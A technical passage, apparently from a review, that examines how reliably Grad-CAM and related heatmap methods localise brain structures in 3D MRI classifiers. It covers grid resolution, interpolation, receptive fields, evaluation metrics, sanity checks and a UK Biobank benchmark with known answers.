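Bhati and colleagues give the example of a volume with 128 voxels per side and four pooling stages. The final grid has 8 cells per side, so each cell covers 16 × 16 × 16 voxels, or about 4.1 cubic centimetres if each voxel is 1 cubic millimetre. They warn that such coarse localisation may obscure multiple sclerosis plaques, which are small patches of damage in the brain. A round plaque 5 millimetres across has a volume of about 0.065 cubic centimetres, which is 1.6% of one of these cells and 0.2% of a cell of 33 cubic centimetres.

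The warning is based on arithmetic, not on a test with real plaques, and the cells in many real cases are larger than in the example. At 1 millimetre per voxel, 128 voxels are too few to span an adult brain from front to back. Fitting the whole brain into a volume of that size requires larger voxels, which makes the cells larger too. The number of cells across the brain therefore matters more than the number of voxels in the file.

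| Input and reduction | Final grid | Volume per cell | Share of a cell filled by a 3.5 cm³ hippocampus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 182 × 218 × 182 mm, 32-fold | 6 × 7 × 6 | 33 cm³ | 11% |
| The same, but 16-fold along one axis | 12 × 7 × 6 | 16 cm³ | 21% |
| The same volume resampled to 128 voxels per side, 16-fold | 8 × 8 × 8 | 14 cm³ | 25% |
| 128 × 128 × 128 mm, 16-fold | 8 × 8 × 8 | 4.1 cm³ | 85% |

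The network can detect a small lesion even if its final grid is coarse. The final layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 feature maps, so the network describes each block of tissue with 2,048 numbers, some of which can reflect a tiny bright spot or the exact shape of a structure. Grad-CAM adds the weighted maps together, which leaves one number per block. The fine detail can still affect the prediction, but the heatmap cannot show where in the block it was.

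Siegel and colleagues similarly argue that Grad-CAM did badly on brain scans because it assumes objects large enough to show up on a low-resolution map, whereas the features that matter in neuroimaging are often small and subtle. This can explain why a heatmap is too broad, but not why it is brightest in the wrong part of the brain, because a cell that contains the hippocampus could still have the highest value on the grid. Finer maps from earlier layers also failed in most of Siegel and colleagues' tests, so coarseness cannot be the whole explanation.

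### What enlargement adds

Software has to stretch the 252 values over about 7.2 million voxels before anyone can lay the heatmap over the scan. Nearest-neighbour enlargement gives each voxel the value of the closest cell, so the heatmap looks like a stack of large bricks. With linear interpolation, the value at a point between the centres of cells $i$ and $i+1$ along one axis is

$$\tilde L(t) = (1-t)\,L_i + t\,L_{i+1}, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

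where $t$ is the fraction of the distance already covered. If the two cells have the values 2 and 6 and their centres are 32 millimetres apart, the enlarged map shows 3 after 8 millimetres and 4 at the halfway point. Trilinear interpolation blends the eight surrounding cells in the same way. The result looks like a smooth cloud, and a reader could easily take the gradual change in colour for a measurement. But the network supplied only the values 2 and 6, and the same numbers would have appeared in between whatever tissue was there.

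Interpolation also restricts where a heatmap can peak. Each interpolated value is a weighted average of eight cell values and is never higher than the highest of them, so the brightest point always lies at the centre of a cell. The brain volume has 252 cell centres, about 3 centimetres apart. If the hippocampus lies between them, the peak will miss it even when the network used only the hippocampus.

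The size of the cells also limits how much of the heatmap can fall inside a small structure. Suppose one cell has value 1 and the rest have value 0. Both kinds of enlargement give the heatmap a total of about 32,768, because interpolation spreads the brightness out without adding to it. A hippocampus of 3,500 voxels can contain at most 3,500 of that total, or about 11%, even if it lies exactly under the peak. Researchers can raise this share by keeping only the brightest voxels, but those cluster around the centre of the cell regardless of where the hippocampus is.

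Even the outline of a bright area can come from the enlargement. In *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field*, Kim, Koo and colleagues (2020) trace cross-shaped and diamond-shaped patterns in photographs' Grad-CAM heatmaps to the bilinear interpolation used to enlarge the heatmaps. A reader who didn't know this might try to match such a shape to the anatomy on a brain scan.

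In *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps*, Jelitzki, Reichenbach and Windberger (2026) trained seven networks to distinguish people with schizophrenia from healthy people. They enlarged the heatmaps by nearest-neighbour interpolation, which at least leaves the final layer's cells visible as blocks, and they describe the heatmaps as rather coarse. When they measured how much of each heatmap lay inside the brain, they widened the brain's outline to allow for the blurring. When they matched bright voxels to an atlas, they also gave partial credit to the regions next to each voxel. This second correction helps only at the very edge of a region, because it extends only to adjacent voxels and a cell of the final layer is many voxels wide.

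They also compared patients and controls voxel by voxel, and for one network found a connected cluster of 100,743 voxels in which the heatmaps differed. If this network shrank each 128-voxel side of its input 16-fold, as in Bhati and colleagues' example, the cluster would represent only about 25 cells in the final layer, which is much less evidence than 100,743 separate voxels would be.

### A cell depends on more than the tissue beneath it

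A cell's receptive field is nearly always larger than the block of the scan over which enlargement places the cell. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025), a paper on reconstructing medical images, gives a rule for calculating the field's width:

$$r_{l-1} = s_l\,r_l + (k_l - s_l)$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filter in layer $l$, $s_l$ is its stride, and $r_l$ is the width of the field in cells of that layer's output. The calculation starts with one cell, $r = 1$, and works back to the scan. For two layers with filters of width 3 and stride 2, it gives 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 and then 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. The cell therefore depends on 7 voxels along each axis, but when the map is enlarged to the size of the scan, the cell covers only 4.

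For the common version of ResNet-50, the same rule gives a width of 427 voxels at the final layer, while the longest side of the brain volume is 218 voxels. If the network shrinks all three axes equally, each cell in the final layer can use information from almost the whole scan, although the heatmap shows it as a block 3 centimetres wide.

Smaller cells don't guarantee smaller receptive fields. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a residual network on pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, without pooling or strides. Its final grid had one cell per pixel, yet each cell's receptive field was 74 × 74 pixels, larger than the whole picture.

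### How much the distant tissue counts

The rule gives the theoretical receptive field, which includes every voxel that could have even a slight influence. Luo and colleagues introduced the effective receptive field, the smaller region whose influence is not negligible. They measure the influence of an input pixel $x_{ij}$ on a cell $y$ by the derivative $\partial y/\partial x_{ij}$, averaged over many images because the derivative varies between images.

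Pixels in the middle of the field have more influence because they have more routes to the cell. In a stack of layers with filters 3 pixels wide, a pixel at the very edge can reach the cell only by moving inwards at every layer, so there is just one route. A central pixel can go left and then right, or stay where it is, or take any of a large number of other paths that end in the same place. Luo and colleagues show that with many layers the influence approaches a Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve with its peak at the centre. If $n$ layers have equal weights, filters of width $k$ and a stride of 1, its standard deviation is

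$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

Twenty layers with filters 3 pixels wide have a theoretical receptive field of 41 pixels, but $\sigma$ is only about 3.7, so around 95% of the influence comes from the middle 15 pixels. Four times as many layers would make the theoretical field about four times as wide but the effective field only twice as wide.

The proof covers simplified networks, so Luo and colleagues also measured trained ones. One was a residual network for labelling street scenes, with a final grid at one sixteenth of the picture's resolution, so each cell was 16 pixels wide. The theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, but the effective field was only about 100 pixels wide before training and almost 150 afterwards. The trained field was still about nine times as wide as a cell.

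Kim and colleagues made a similar measurement for VGG-16, whose last feature maps have 14 × 14 cells for a 224 × 224 photograph, so each cell is 16 pixels wide. The influence on a cell closely followed a Gaussian, with a standard deviation of about 32 pixels in one direction and 33 in the other. With that spread, less than 4% of the influence comes from the 16 × 16 block that the cell covers in the heatmap. In a three-dimensional network with the same proportions, less than 1% would come from the block that the cell covers.

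It is uncertain whether brain networks have these proportions, because nobody seems to have published such measurements for a three-dimensional medical classifier. The nearest evidence comes from medical networks that do other tasks. *Demystifying the Effect of Receptive Field Size in U-Net Models* (2024) compares theoretical and effective fields in networks that outline organs and other structures, including kidneys, lungs and the thyroid. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* notes that a small version of its reconstruction network has a theoretical field of 49 × 49 pixels but that far fewer pixels affect the output. The field has to be measured rather than inferred from accuracy, because *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) found no consistent relationship between the two in residual networks trained on photographs.

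The Gaussian peaks at the centre, so the tissue under a cell influences it more than any other block of the same size, which is somewhat reassuring for users of Grad-CAM. Luo and colleagues conclude that feature maps may keep a good deal of information about position even after many layers, which would help to explain why Grad-CAM locates objects in photographs as well as it does. But the Gaussian describes an average over many images. In a particular scan, a sharp edge or a large ventricle some distance away could contribute more than the tissue at the centre. A Grad-CAM or HiResCAM heatmap could therefore show a bright block over the hippocampus when the network responded mainly to something several centimetres away.

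Kim and colleagues propose an enlargement that takes the receptive field into account. Each cell adds a Gaussian as wide as its measured effective field, instead of blending only with its neighbours:

$$\tilde L(x,y) = \sum_{i,j} L_{ij}\,\exp\left[-\frac{(x-x_i)^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{(y-y_j)^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right]$$

where $(x_i, y_j)$ is the position of cell $(i,j)$ in the photograph. They combined this with the cell-by-cell products that HiResCAM uses and left out the ReLU. To test the result, they dimmed each photograph wherever the heatmap was low and recorded how far the network's confidence fell. It fell by 46.6% with Grad-CAM and by 21.9% with their method. Much of this advantage came from broader heatmaps, which leave more of the picture visible. When both methods had to keep exactly half of the pixels, the figures were 47.9% and 39.9%. Since the method changes the weights as well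 as the enlargement, the remaining difference doesn't show that the Gaussian alone helps.

On a brain scan, this enlargement would produce an even broader patch than trilinear interpolation, but the breadth would reflect how far away each cell's evidence may have originated. The measurement it needs takes little computation. A researcher can set the gradient to 1 at a single cell of the final layer and 0 everywhere else, backpropagate to the scan, and average the result over a few hundred people's scans.

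## How a heatmap is tested

Averaging, clipping and coarse cells can put a bright patch in the wrong place, but we can't work out from the arithmetic how often this happens. To find out, researchers use three kinds of test, though a bad heatmap can do well on any one of them. They compare the heatmap with a region it ought to mark, scramble the network's weights to see whether the heatmap changes, or delete the highlighted tissue from the image and measure how the prediction changes.

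### Scoring a heatmap against a region

Relevance mass accuracy is the share of a heatmap's total value that lies inside the ground-truth mask, the region that a correct heatmap should mark in that test:

$$\mathrm{RMA} = \frac{\sum_{v\in M} H_v}{\sum_{v} H_v}$$

Here $H_v$ is the heatmap's value at voxel $v$ and $M$ is the mask. Siegel and colleagues took the measure from *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), a benchmark of questions about objects in pictures. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues use the same ratio but call it the energy-based pointing game in *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026).

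A heatmap with the same value everywhere scores the mask's share of the volume, so that share is the chance level. A hippocampus of 3,500 voxels takes up 0.25% of a brain of 1.4 million voxels, so a score of only 5% is 20 times chance. Siegel and colleagues widened their masks for brain structures by 2 millimetres, because the edge of a structure carries information about its volume. This roughly doubles both the size of a hippocampus mask and the chance level.

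Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues divide the score by the share of the image that the mask covers. They call the result lift, and a lift of 1 is equal to chance. In their tests, Grad-CAM's median score was 71.2% on photographs and only 3.4% on brain MRI slices with a tumour, but its median lift was similar, at 1.53 on photographs and 1.65 on MRI slices. The objects filled 44.4% of the photograph on average, and the tumours 3.3% of the slice. Lift can also mislead, because it cannot exceed 1 divided by the mask's share. The maximum is about 2.25 for an average object and about 30 for an average tumour, so Grad-CAM came fairly close to the maximum on photographs but was far below it on tumours.

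The pointing game scores a hit if the heatmap's brightest point lies inside the mask. For a point chosen at random, the chance of a hit equals the fraction of the image that the mask covers. Grad-CAM hit 89.0% of the objects and 19.9% of the tumours. Beating random pointing is weak evidence of localisation, though, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so always pointing at the centre would beat it too. Similarly, in aligned brain scans, a heatmap that peaked at the same coordinates in everyone would hit a large structure there nearly every time, whatever the network did.

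To compute their true positive rate, Siegel and colleagues score each brain region by the 99th percentile of the heatmap values inside it, the value that only 1% of its voxels exceed. They then rank the regions and count a hit if the correct one is in the top three. They chose three because small neighbours of the correct region sometimes ranked very high and might carry information about its border. With 101 regions, a random ranking would score a hit in about 3% of scans. That 3% is an average over targets, and a heatmap that always marked the same region would score 100% when that region was the target and close to zero for most others.

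Their false positive rate also differs from the usual statistical one. They widen the mask by 2 centimetres, take the 99th percentile of the values inside it, and count any brighter value outside it as a false positive. If the values inside and outside had the same distribution, 1% of the outside voxels would be false positives. A broad heatmap can still get a low rate if its peak lies within the widened mask, so this measure penalises misplaced peaks more than blur.

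Overlap measures need a threshold, which turns the heatmap into a bright area $B$ with a definite edge. The two common ones are the Dice coefficient and intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,|B\cap M|}{|B|+|M|}, \qquad \mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|B\cap M|}{|B\cup M|}$$

Dice and IoU both run from 0 to 1, and Dice equals $2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1+\mathrm{IoU})$. If the bright area covers a fraction $b$ of the image, the mask covers a fraction $m$, and their positions are unrelated, Dice is about $2bm/(b+m)$. The chance level therefore depends on both the threshold and the target's size.

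| Chance level | Hippocampus (0.25% of the brain) | Tumour (3.3% of the slice) | Photographed object (44% of the picture) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance mass accuracy | 0.25% | 3.3% | 44% |
| Pointing game | 0.25% | 3.3% | 44% |
| Dice, bright area as large as the target | 0.25% | 3.3% | 44% |
| IoU, bright area as large as the target | 0.13% | 1.7% | 28% |

Blurred heatmaps also get higher overlap scores when targets are large. On the photographs, Grad-CAM++, a variant that averages the derivatives in a more complex way, had a higher IoU than Grad-CAM (42.8% against 37.8%) but a lower lift (1.40 against 1.53).

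### A Dice score of 0.94 that may mean very little

Kan, Aliev and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of 3D CNNs for Brain MRI Data Classification*, trained a small three-dimensional network to distinguish men from women using brain scans of 1,113 healthy young adults. Its accuracy was 92%. They made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Meaningful Perturbations, which searches for the smallest area whose blurring changes the network's output. There was no ground-truth mask, so they measured how well the heatmaps matched one another. The Dice coefficient was 0.94 for two pairs of methods and 0.93 for the third, which they took as a sign of stable and trustworthy predictions.

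The thresholds undermine that conclusion. Kan and colleagues chose them to set everything outside the brain to zero, using 0.65 for two of the methods and 0.04 for Guided Backpropagation. A threshold just high enough to remove the background can still keep most of the brain. By the formula above, two unrelated areas that each fill 94% of the brain have a Dice coefficient of 0.94. Kan and colleagues don't give the size of their areas, so the score could reflect real agreement about particular regions or only that all three heatmaps lie inside the same brain. Repeating the calculation on a network with random weights would have shown how much agreement the thresholds alone produce.

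Even real agreement between methods would be weak evidence, because methods that share an assumption can make the same error. Kan and colleagues also report that Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation were highly sensitive to the slightest changes in the network's weights, which is hard to reconcile with calling the results stable.

### Where the correct region comes from

The easiest mask to obtain is an expert's outline of a tumour or lesion. Like the boxes around objects in photographs, it tests plausibility, unless separate evidence shows that the network depends on the outlined region. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suspect that their network recognised gliomas partly by swelling and displaced tissue around the tumour, which lie outside the outline. One could check whether a network needs the outlined region by blanking it out in every scan and training the network again. If the retrained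 network can no longer do the task, the information it needed must have been in that region.

Outlines are also imperfect, because experts can miss lesions or include healthy tissue (Wilming, Ozseker and colleagues, 2026, *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images*).

Artificial lesions avoid both problems. A researcher adds a blob to half of a set of healthy scans and trains a network to tell the altered scans from the rest. The blob is the only systematic difference, so a network that succeeds must have used it. Siegel and colleagues object that this turns the task into spotting artificial patterns, and that a heatmap method might do well on those but badly on natural anatomy.

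Wilming and colleagues make the lesions more realistic. Their method, LLIFT, fills a user-drawn box on a healthy slice of brain MRI with lesion-like tissue and leaves every pixel outside the box unchanged. One version uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. This version learns what lesions look like from labels alone, without outlines. The other adapts Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator.

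LLIFT is still some way from a clinical test. The "pathological" scans used to train it were healthy slices with artificial lesions made of smoothed noise. By a standard measure of distance between sets of images, the first version's output was about as far from those scans (41.69) as untouched healthy slices were (41.75). Wilming and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the small size of the altered area, but it means the evidence for realism comes from visual inspection. The second version sometimes produced holes in the tissue instead of lesions. Both versions work on two-dimensional slices, and Wilming and colleagues have not yet used them to score any heatmaps.

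Another difficulty is that lesions stand out, and more realism would not change that. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, on half of each in another, and on none in a third. The first network clearly used the watermark. Its score for separating the two animals (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer went with dogs.

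Clark and colleagues then applied five heatmap methods, including two versions of LRP, to all three kinds of network. The heatmaps highlighted the watermark every time. Whether a test picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance given to that area, while the network's training set explained at most 3%. A simple edge detector, which uses no information from any network, gave similar maps.

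Part of this may be faithful, because the watermark did affect the output of the networks that had never seen one. They did slightly worse when half of the test pictures had a watermark (0.87 against 0.90). The five methods did not include Grad-CAM, but the experiment suggests a control for any test with inserted lesions. A second network can be trained on scans where the lesion is equally common in both groups, and its heatmap should mark the lesion less than the first network's does.

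The remaining option is to leave the scans unaltered and choose a target that the model can predict from only one region. Siegel and colleagues did this with corrected phenotypes, measures of a single brain structure from which they removed the variation shared with the rest of the brain.

### Tissue that helps without being informative

A network may need to use tissue that is unrelated to what it predicts. Suppose it must tell whether a hippocampus is small for the size of the head. Head size alone doesn't help predict the answer, because large and small heads are equally likely to contain a relatively small hippocampus. But the network needs head size to judge whether the hippocampus is relatively small. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines it as a feature that has no relationship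 to the target but still reduces the prediction error.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses the problem with two features. In its simplest form, $y$ is the target, $x_2$ is unrelated to $y$, and the other feature mixes the two:

$$x_1 = y + x_2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad y = x_1 - x_2$$

The best model subtracts $x_2$ from $x_1$ and makes no errors. Its derivatives are 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, so a gradient heatmap gives both features the same importance, although $x_2$ on its own predicts nothing. In the brain example, the heatmap might mark the skull's inner edge as strongly as the hippocampus.

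Whether this is a mistake depends on what the heatmap is meant to show. The model does use $x_2$, so the heatmap is faithful to the model, but a doctor who reads it as a map of the disease would be wrong. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) similarly warns that a high score for a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, does not necessarily mean that the model bases its decision on that attribute. The model may only be removing the attribute's influence from other features, and a heatmap does not distinguish between the two cases.

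If the mask contains only the hippocampus, relevance mass accuracy also counts any relevance on a suppressor as an error. Corrected phenotypes have this problem because a network has to estimate the variation that Siegel and colleagues removed. They accept the lower score because they think a medical heatmap should prioritise regions directly related to the target.

### Randomising the network's weights

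In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heatmaps without using masks. They reasoned that a heatmap which explains a trained network should change when the network loses what it has learned. They replaced the weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the image, and compared each new heatmap with the original. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise.

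Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their heatmaps hardly changed when every weight was random. Guided Backpropagation is one of the three methods that Kan and colleagues compared, so its close match with Grad-CAM is not reassuring. The results also depend on the similarity measure. By the structural similarity index, which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, Grad-CAM's heatmaps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

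Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues repeated the weight test in 2026 on 60 slices of brain MRI, with five sets of random weights. The figures are rank correlations between the heatmaps before and after, ignoring the sign, so a lower number means a bigger change:

| Method | Classifier layer random | Random back to a middle block | Random back to a shallow block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.387 |
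| LayerCAM | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 | 0.355 | 0.364 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 | 0.278 | 0.302 |
| HiResCAM | 0.265 | 0.276 | 0.304 |

Eigen-CAM's correlation had to be perfect because it shows the main pattern in the feature maps and never uses the output score, so randomising the layers after those maps cannot change it. LayerCAM uses the score's derivatives, but its heatmap also barely changed. Both heatmaps changed a good deal once the randomisation reached the layers that produce the feature maps. They therefore depend on the network, but hardly at all on how it turns features into a diagnosis. For the methods in the lower rows, the figures for deeper randomisation varied too much between sets of random weights to support a ranking.

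In the pointing game on the same collection of scans, LayerCAM hit the tumour in 30.7% of slices and Grad-CAM in 19.9%. These scores alone are not enough to choose between the two methods, because LayerCAM's heatmap looks nearly the same when the network can no longer tell one tumour from another.

Passing the randomisation test proves much less than failing it. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show that pure noise scores very well, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. They also argue that a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same when the later layers are randomised. If the early layers don't respond to a blank patch of background, no weights in the later layers can make the network use it, so the patch should stay dark throughout. In a residual network, connections that skip over layers carry much of the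 signal past the random weights, so even the output can stay similar. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly under randomisation but beat plain gradients in tests that covered parts of the image.

Whether a method passes also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that Guided Backpropagation passes when the pictures contain two kinds of object and the network must learn to use one and ignore the other.

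None of this tests whether a heatmap marks the right place. The test requires only that the heatmap change when the weights change, and Grad-CAM's does because its derivatives change with the weights. A method that passes this test produced the heatmaps that marked the heart instead of the lungs in the chest scans.

### Deleting what the heatmap highlights

Deletion tests check the heatmap against the network's behaviour. The researcher divides the image into patches, ranks them by their heatmap values, and replaces them one group at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. If the heatmap is faithful, the network's confidence should drop quickly, giving a small area under the curve of confidence against the amount deleted. Insertion tests start with an empty image and add patches until it is complete, and a large area is better. Deleting patches in random order gives the chance level.

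Removing a patch means putting something else in its place. A brain with a black hole in it is unlike any image in the training data, so the network's confidence may fall because of the hole and not because of the missing tissue. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues had this problem with their own method, which located brain tumours better than Grad-CAM but did worse on deletion (0.510 against Grad-CAM's 0.465, where lower is better). They attribute the worse score to the unnatural images, since the method did slightly better than Grad-CAM on photographs. Another possible explanation is that their heatmap follows the tumour more closely than the network does, and the test cannot distinguish between the two.

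Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the replacement matters. Their network sorted breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They deleted patches in four ways: with a value far below the normal range (black), with one far above it (white), with the lowest value in the scan, and by making the network skip the patch altogether. The areas under the deletion curves were:

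| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Lowest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Network skips the patch | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM was barely distinguishable from random order and HiResCAM was slightly worse than random. When the network skipped the patches, both were clearly better than random. Grad-CAM's score hardly changed across the four rows, but the random score changed because black patches ruined the prediction wherever they fell. A researcher who tested only black patches would have concluded that Grad-CAM's heatmaps were close to worthless.

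Grad-CAM was best or nearly best in every row and had the highest insertion score (0.637, against 0.583 for HiResCAM and 0.505 for random order). In the malignant scan that Poolpol and colleagues show, its heatmap was more diffuse than those of the other methods that explain a particular class, so a sharper heatmap is not necessarily more faithful. But the network was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches and calculates how much attention to give each one. This design makes skipping possible, and a convolutional network has no equivalent. HiResCAM's proof doesn't cover this network either. The network was also right in only 57% of cases.

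Another remedy is to retrain the network on the damaged images, so that images with holes are no longer unlike its training data. Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Occlusion*, note that this can leak information, because the shape of the hole may reveal what was there. They used ROAD (Remove and Debias), which reduces the leak by filling in removed pixels from their surroundings.

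Their convolutional network was used to detect prostate cancer in microscope images of tissue from 10 patients. They removed between 10% and 50% of the pixels, starting with the brightest in each heatmap. The network's score fell further when the pixels were chosen by CAM, Grad-CAM++ or HiResCAM than when they were chosen by LRP or occlusion. Occlusion, which Selvaraju and colleagues had used to check Grad-CAM, covers the image patch by patch. Its weaker result is surprising because it directly measures the effect of covering tissue. Perhaps the effect of covering one area is a poor predictor of the effect of removing many at once.

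Krebs and colleagues left out plain Grad-CAM, but its result is easy to infer. Their network takes the highest value of each feature map and feeds these values into one linear layer. The derivative is then $w_k$ at the brightest cell of map $k$ and zero elsewhere, so its average is $w_k/Z$, and Grad-CAM matches CAM just as it does with global average pooling. The test would therefore have deleted the brightest pixels in the same order for both methods. This is good evidence that Grad-CAM can be faithful on medical images, at least where the network detects small, distinct patterns such as enlarged cell nuclei, which are more like objects in a photograph than like a slightly thinner cortex.

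## A test with known answers on 45,000 brain scans

Siegel and colleagues tested heatmap methods because different methods had given contradictory results for the same network in patients with multiple sclerosis. They trained networks on unaltered scans to predict measurements that each depend on one known brain structure, then checked whether the heatmaps marked that structure. SmoothGrad ranked the correct structure among its top three regions in at least 99% of scans for all eight structures in the comparison. Grad-CAM at the final convolutional layer did so in 84% of scans for one structure and in practically none for two others.

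### A target that depends on one structure

The scans come from UK Biobank, a very large British health study that also supplies automatic measurements of each brain. Siegel and colleagues chose ten of these measurements as targets. Two are the average brightness of the pallidum and the putamen, and four are the volumes of the hippocampus, caudate, lateral ventricle and brain stem. (The pallidum, putamen and caudate are neighbouring clusters of grey matter deep in the brain.) The other four are the thickness of the cortex in the postcentral gyrus and the short insular gyrus, and its area in the orbital gyrus and the gyrus rectus. (A gyrus is a ridge on the brain's surface.) Apart from brain stem volume, each target was measured in one hemisphere only.

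A raw measurement won't do, because a network can predict it from the ventricles or from the size of the head. To remove this shared variation, Siegel and colleagues collected the other measurements, 99 for deep structures and 444 for the cortex, and left out every measurement of the target structure in either hemisphere. Principal component analysis turned this collection into components, each a weighted sum of measurements that tend to vary together. The leading component might largely reflect the size of the brain. They then fitted a linear regression of the raw measurement on the components and kept the part that the regression could not predict:

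$$c = y - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{J}\beta_j\,p_j$$

Here $y$ is the raw measurement, $p_j$ is the person's value on component $j$, the $\beta$s are the fitted coefficients, $J$ is the number of components and $c$ is the corrected phenotype. If a person's other measurements predict a hippocampal volume of 3.6 cubic centimetres and the measured volume is 3.4, their corrected phenotype is −0.2 cubic centimetres.

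Using too few components leaves in some shared variation, while using too many starts to remove the local signal as well. Siegel and colleagues increased $J$ in small steps, mapped which voxels correlated with the corrected phenotype across 5,000 people, and picked by eye the value that best confined the correlations to the target. Some of the values they report must be wrong, because their table lists 175 components for the pallidum and 99 measurements can yield at most 99. Repeating the procedure would require the correct values, but the next check doesn't depend on them because it used the finished targets.

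For that check, they set the voxels of the target structure to zero in every scan and trained new networks on the masked scans. They measured performance by R², the share of the variation between people that the predictions account for. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than using the average for everyone. For the pallidum, R² fell from 0.74 to 0.00.

| Corrected phenotype | R², whole scan | R², structure masked | Share of correlated voxels inside the target mask |
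|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 0.74 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Putamen, brightness | 0.74 | 0.00 | 97% |
| Caudate, volume | 0.88 | 0.03 | 99% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.72 | 0.04 | 90% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0.51 | 0.00 | 60% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.27 | 0.00 | 52% |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.46 | 0.00 | 96% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.41 | 0.00 | 97% |
| Lateral ventricle, volume | 0.71 | 0.00 | 97% |
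| Brain stem, volume | 0.77 | 0.31 | 45% |

Nine of the ten targets passed. Siegel and colleagues attribute the brain stem's failure to its large, distinct shape and its many connections. For the other nine, a network that predicts well must be using the target structure or nearby tissue.

How close is unclear, because their manuscript on corrected phenotypes gives two widths for the margin removed around each structure: 20 millimetres in the methods section and 2 millimetres in the appendix. If the margin was 20 millimetres, the check shows only that tissue farther away than that cannot predict the target by itself. The wider margin fits their definition of the false positive rate, which ignores everything within 20 millimetres of the structure. A heatmap that peaks 10 millimetres outside the hippocampus may therefore be wrong, but the masking check doesn't prove it.

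### Two-region diseases, lesions and age

Single structures were the first of four stages, each closer to clinical use and with a less certain answer than the last. In the second, Siegel and colleagues invented two "artificial diseases". People counted as patients if one corrected phenotype was in the top 40% and another was in the bottom 40%. One disease combined a large gyrus rectus area with a small caudate, the other a thick postcentral gyrus with a small hippocampus. Dropping everyone in the middle fifth on either measure left about 29,000 people for each disease, a quarter of them patients. The networks classified 83% and 80% of people correctly, a modest result given that calling everyone healthy would have been right for about 75%.

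The third stage used white matter hyperintensities, small areas of damage that look bright on a T2-FLAIR scan and become more common with stroke and dementia. The network predicted their total volume, and software outlined each person's lesions to provide the ground-truth mask. Of the tests with a mask, this was the most realistic. Siegel and colleagues did not correct the target for shared variation or report a masking check, so the network could have relied partly on other signs of ageing, but with an R² of 0.93 it probably measured the lesions themselves.

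The fourth stage, brain age, has no ground-truth mask. Instead, the researchers took the 17 highest-ranked of 101 brain regions for each person and counted how many appeared in a published list of 17 regions that change with age. A random ranking would match about 17% of the list. The researchers acknowledge that this tests whether the highlighted regions are plausible, not whether the network used them.

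SmoothGrad did well in all four stages. It was the best method for locating lesions, though its maps for individual people were less sharp there than for single structures. Grad-CAM continued to fail on lesions. The main chart can exaggerate the differences between methods because it rescales the scores for each task so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1. The true positive rates for single structures are easier to interpret.

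### Grad-CAM found some structures and missed others

For most of the tests, Siegel and colleagues used a three-dimensional ResNet-50 and scored the heatmaps on a held-out tenth of the participants, about 4,570 people. The table leaves out the ventricle and the brain stem, for which the paper gives no true positive rates.

| Target | Grad-CAM, true positive rate | SmoothGrad, true positive rate | LRP, false positive rate (four rule sets) | SmoothGrad, false positive rate |
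|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caudate | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.00 |
| Pallidum | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.11–0.45 | 0.01 |
| Orbital gyrus | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.23–0.35 | 0.05 |
| Gyrus rectus | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.08–0.22 | 0.02 |
| Postcentral gyrus | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.63–0.86 | 0.22 |
| Hippocampus | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.41–0.72 | 0.00 |
| Putamen | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.26–0.48 | 0.01 |
| Short insular gyrus | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.86–0.99 | 0.04 |

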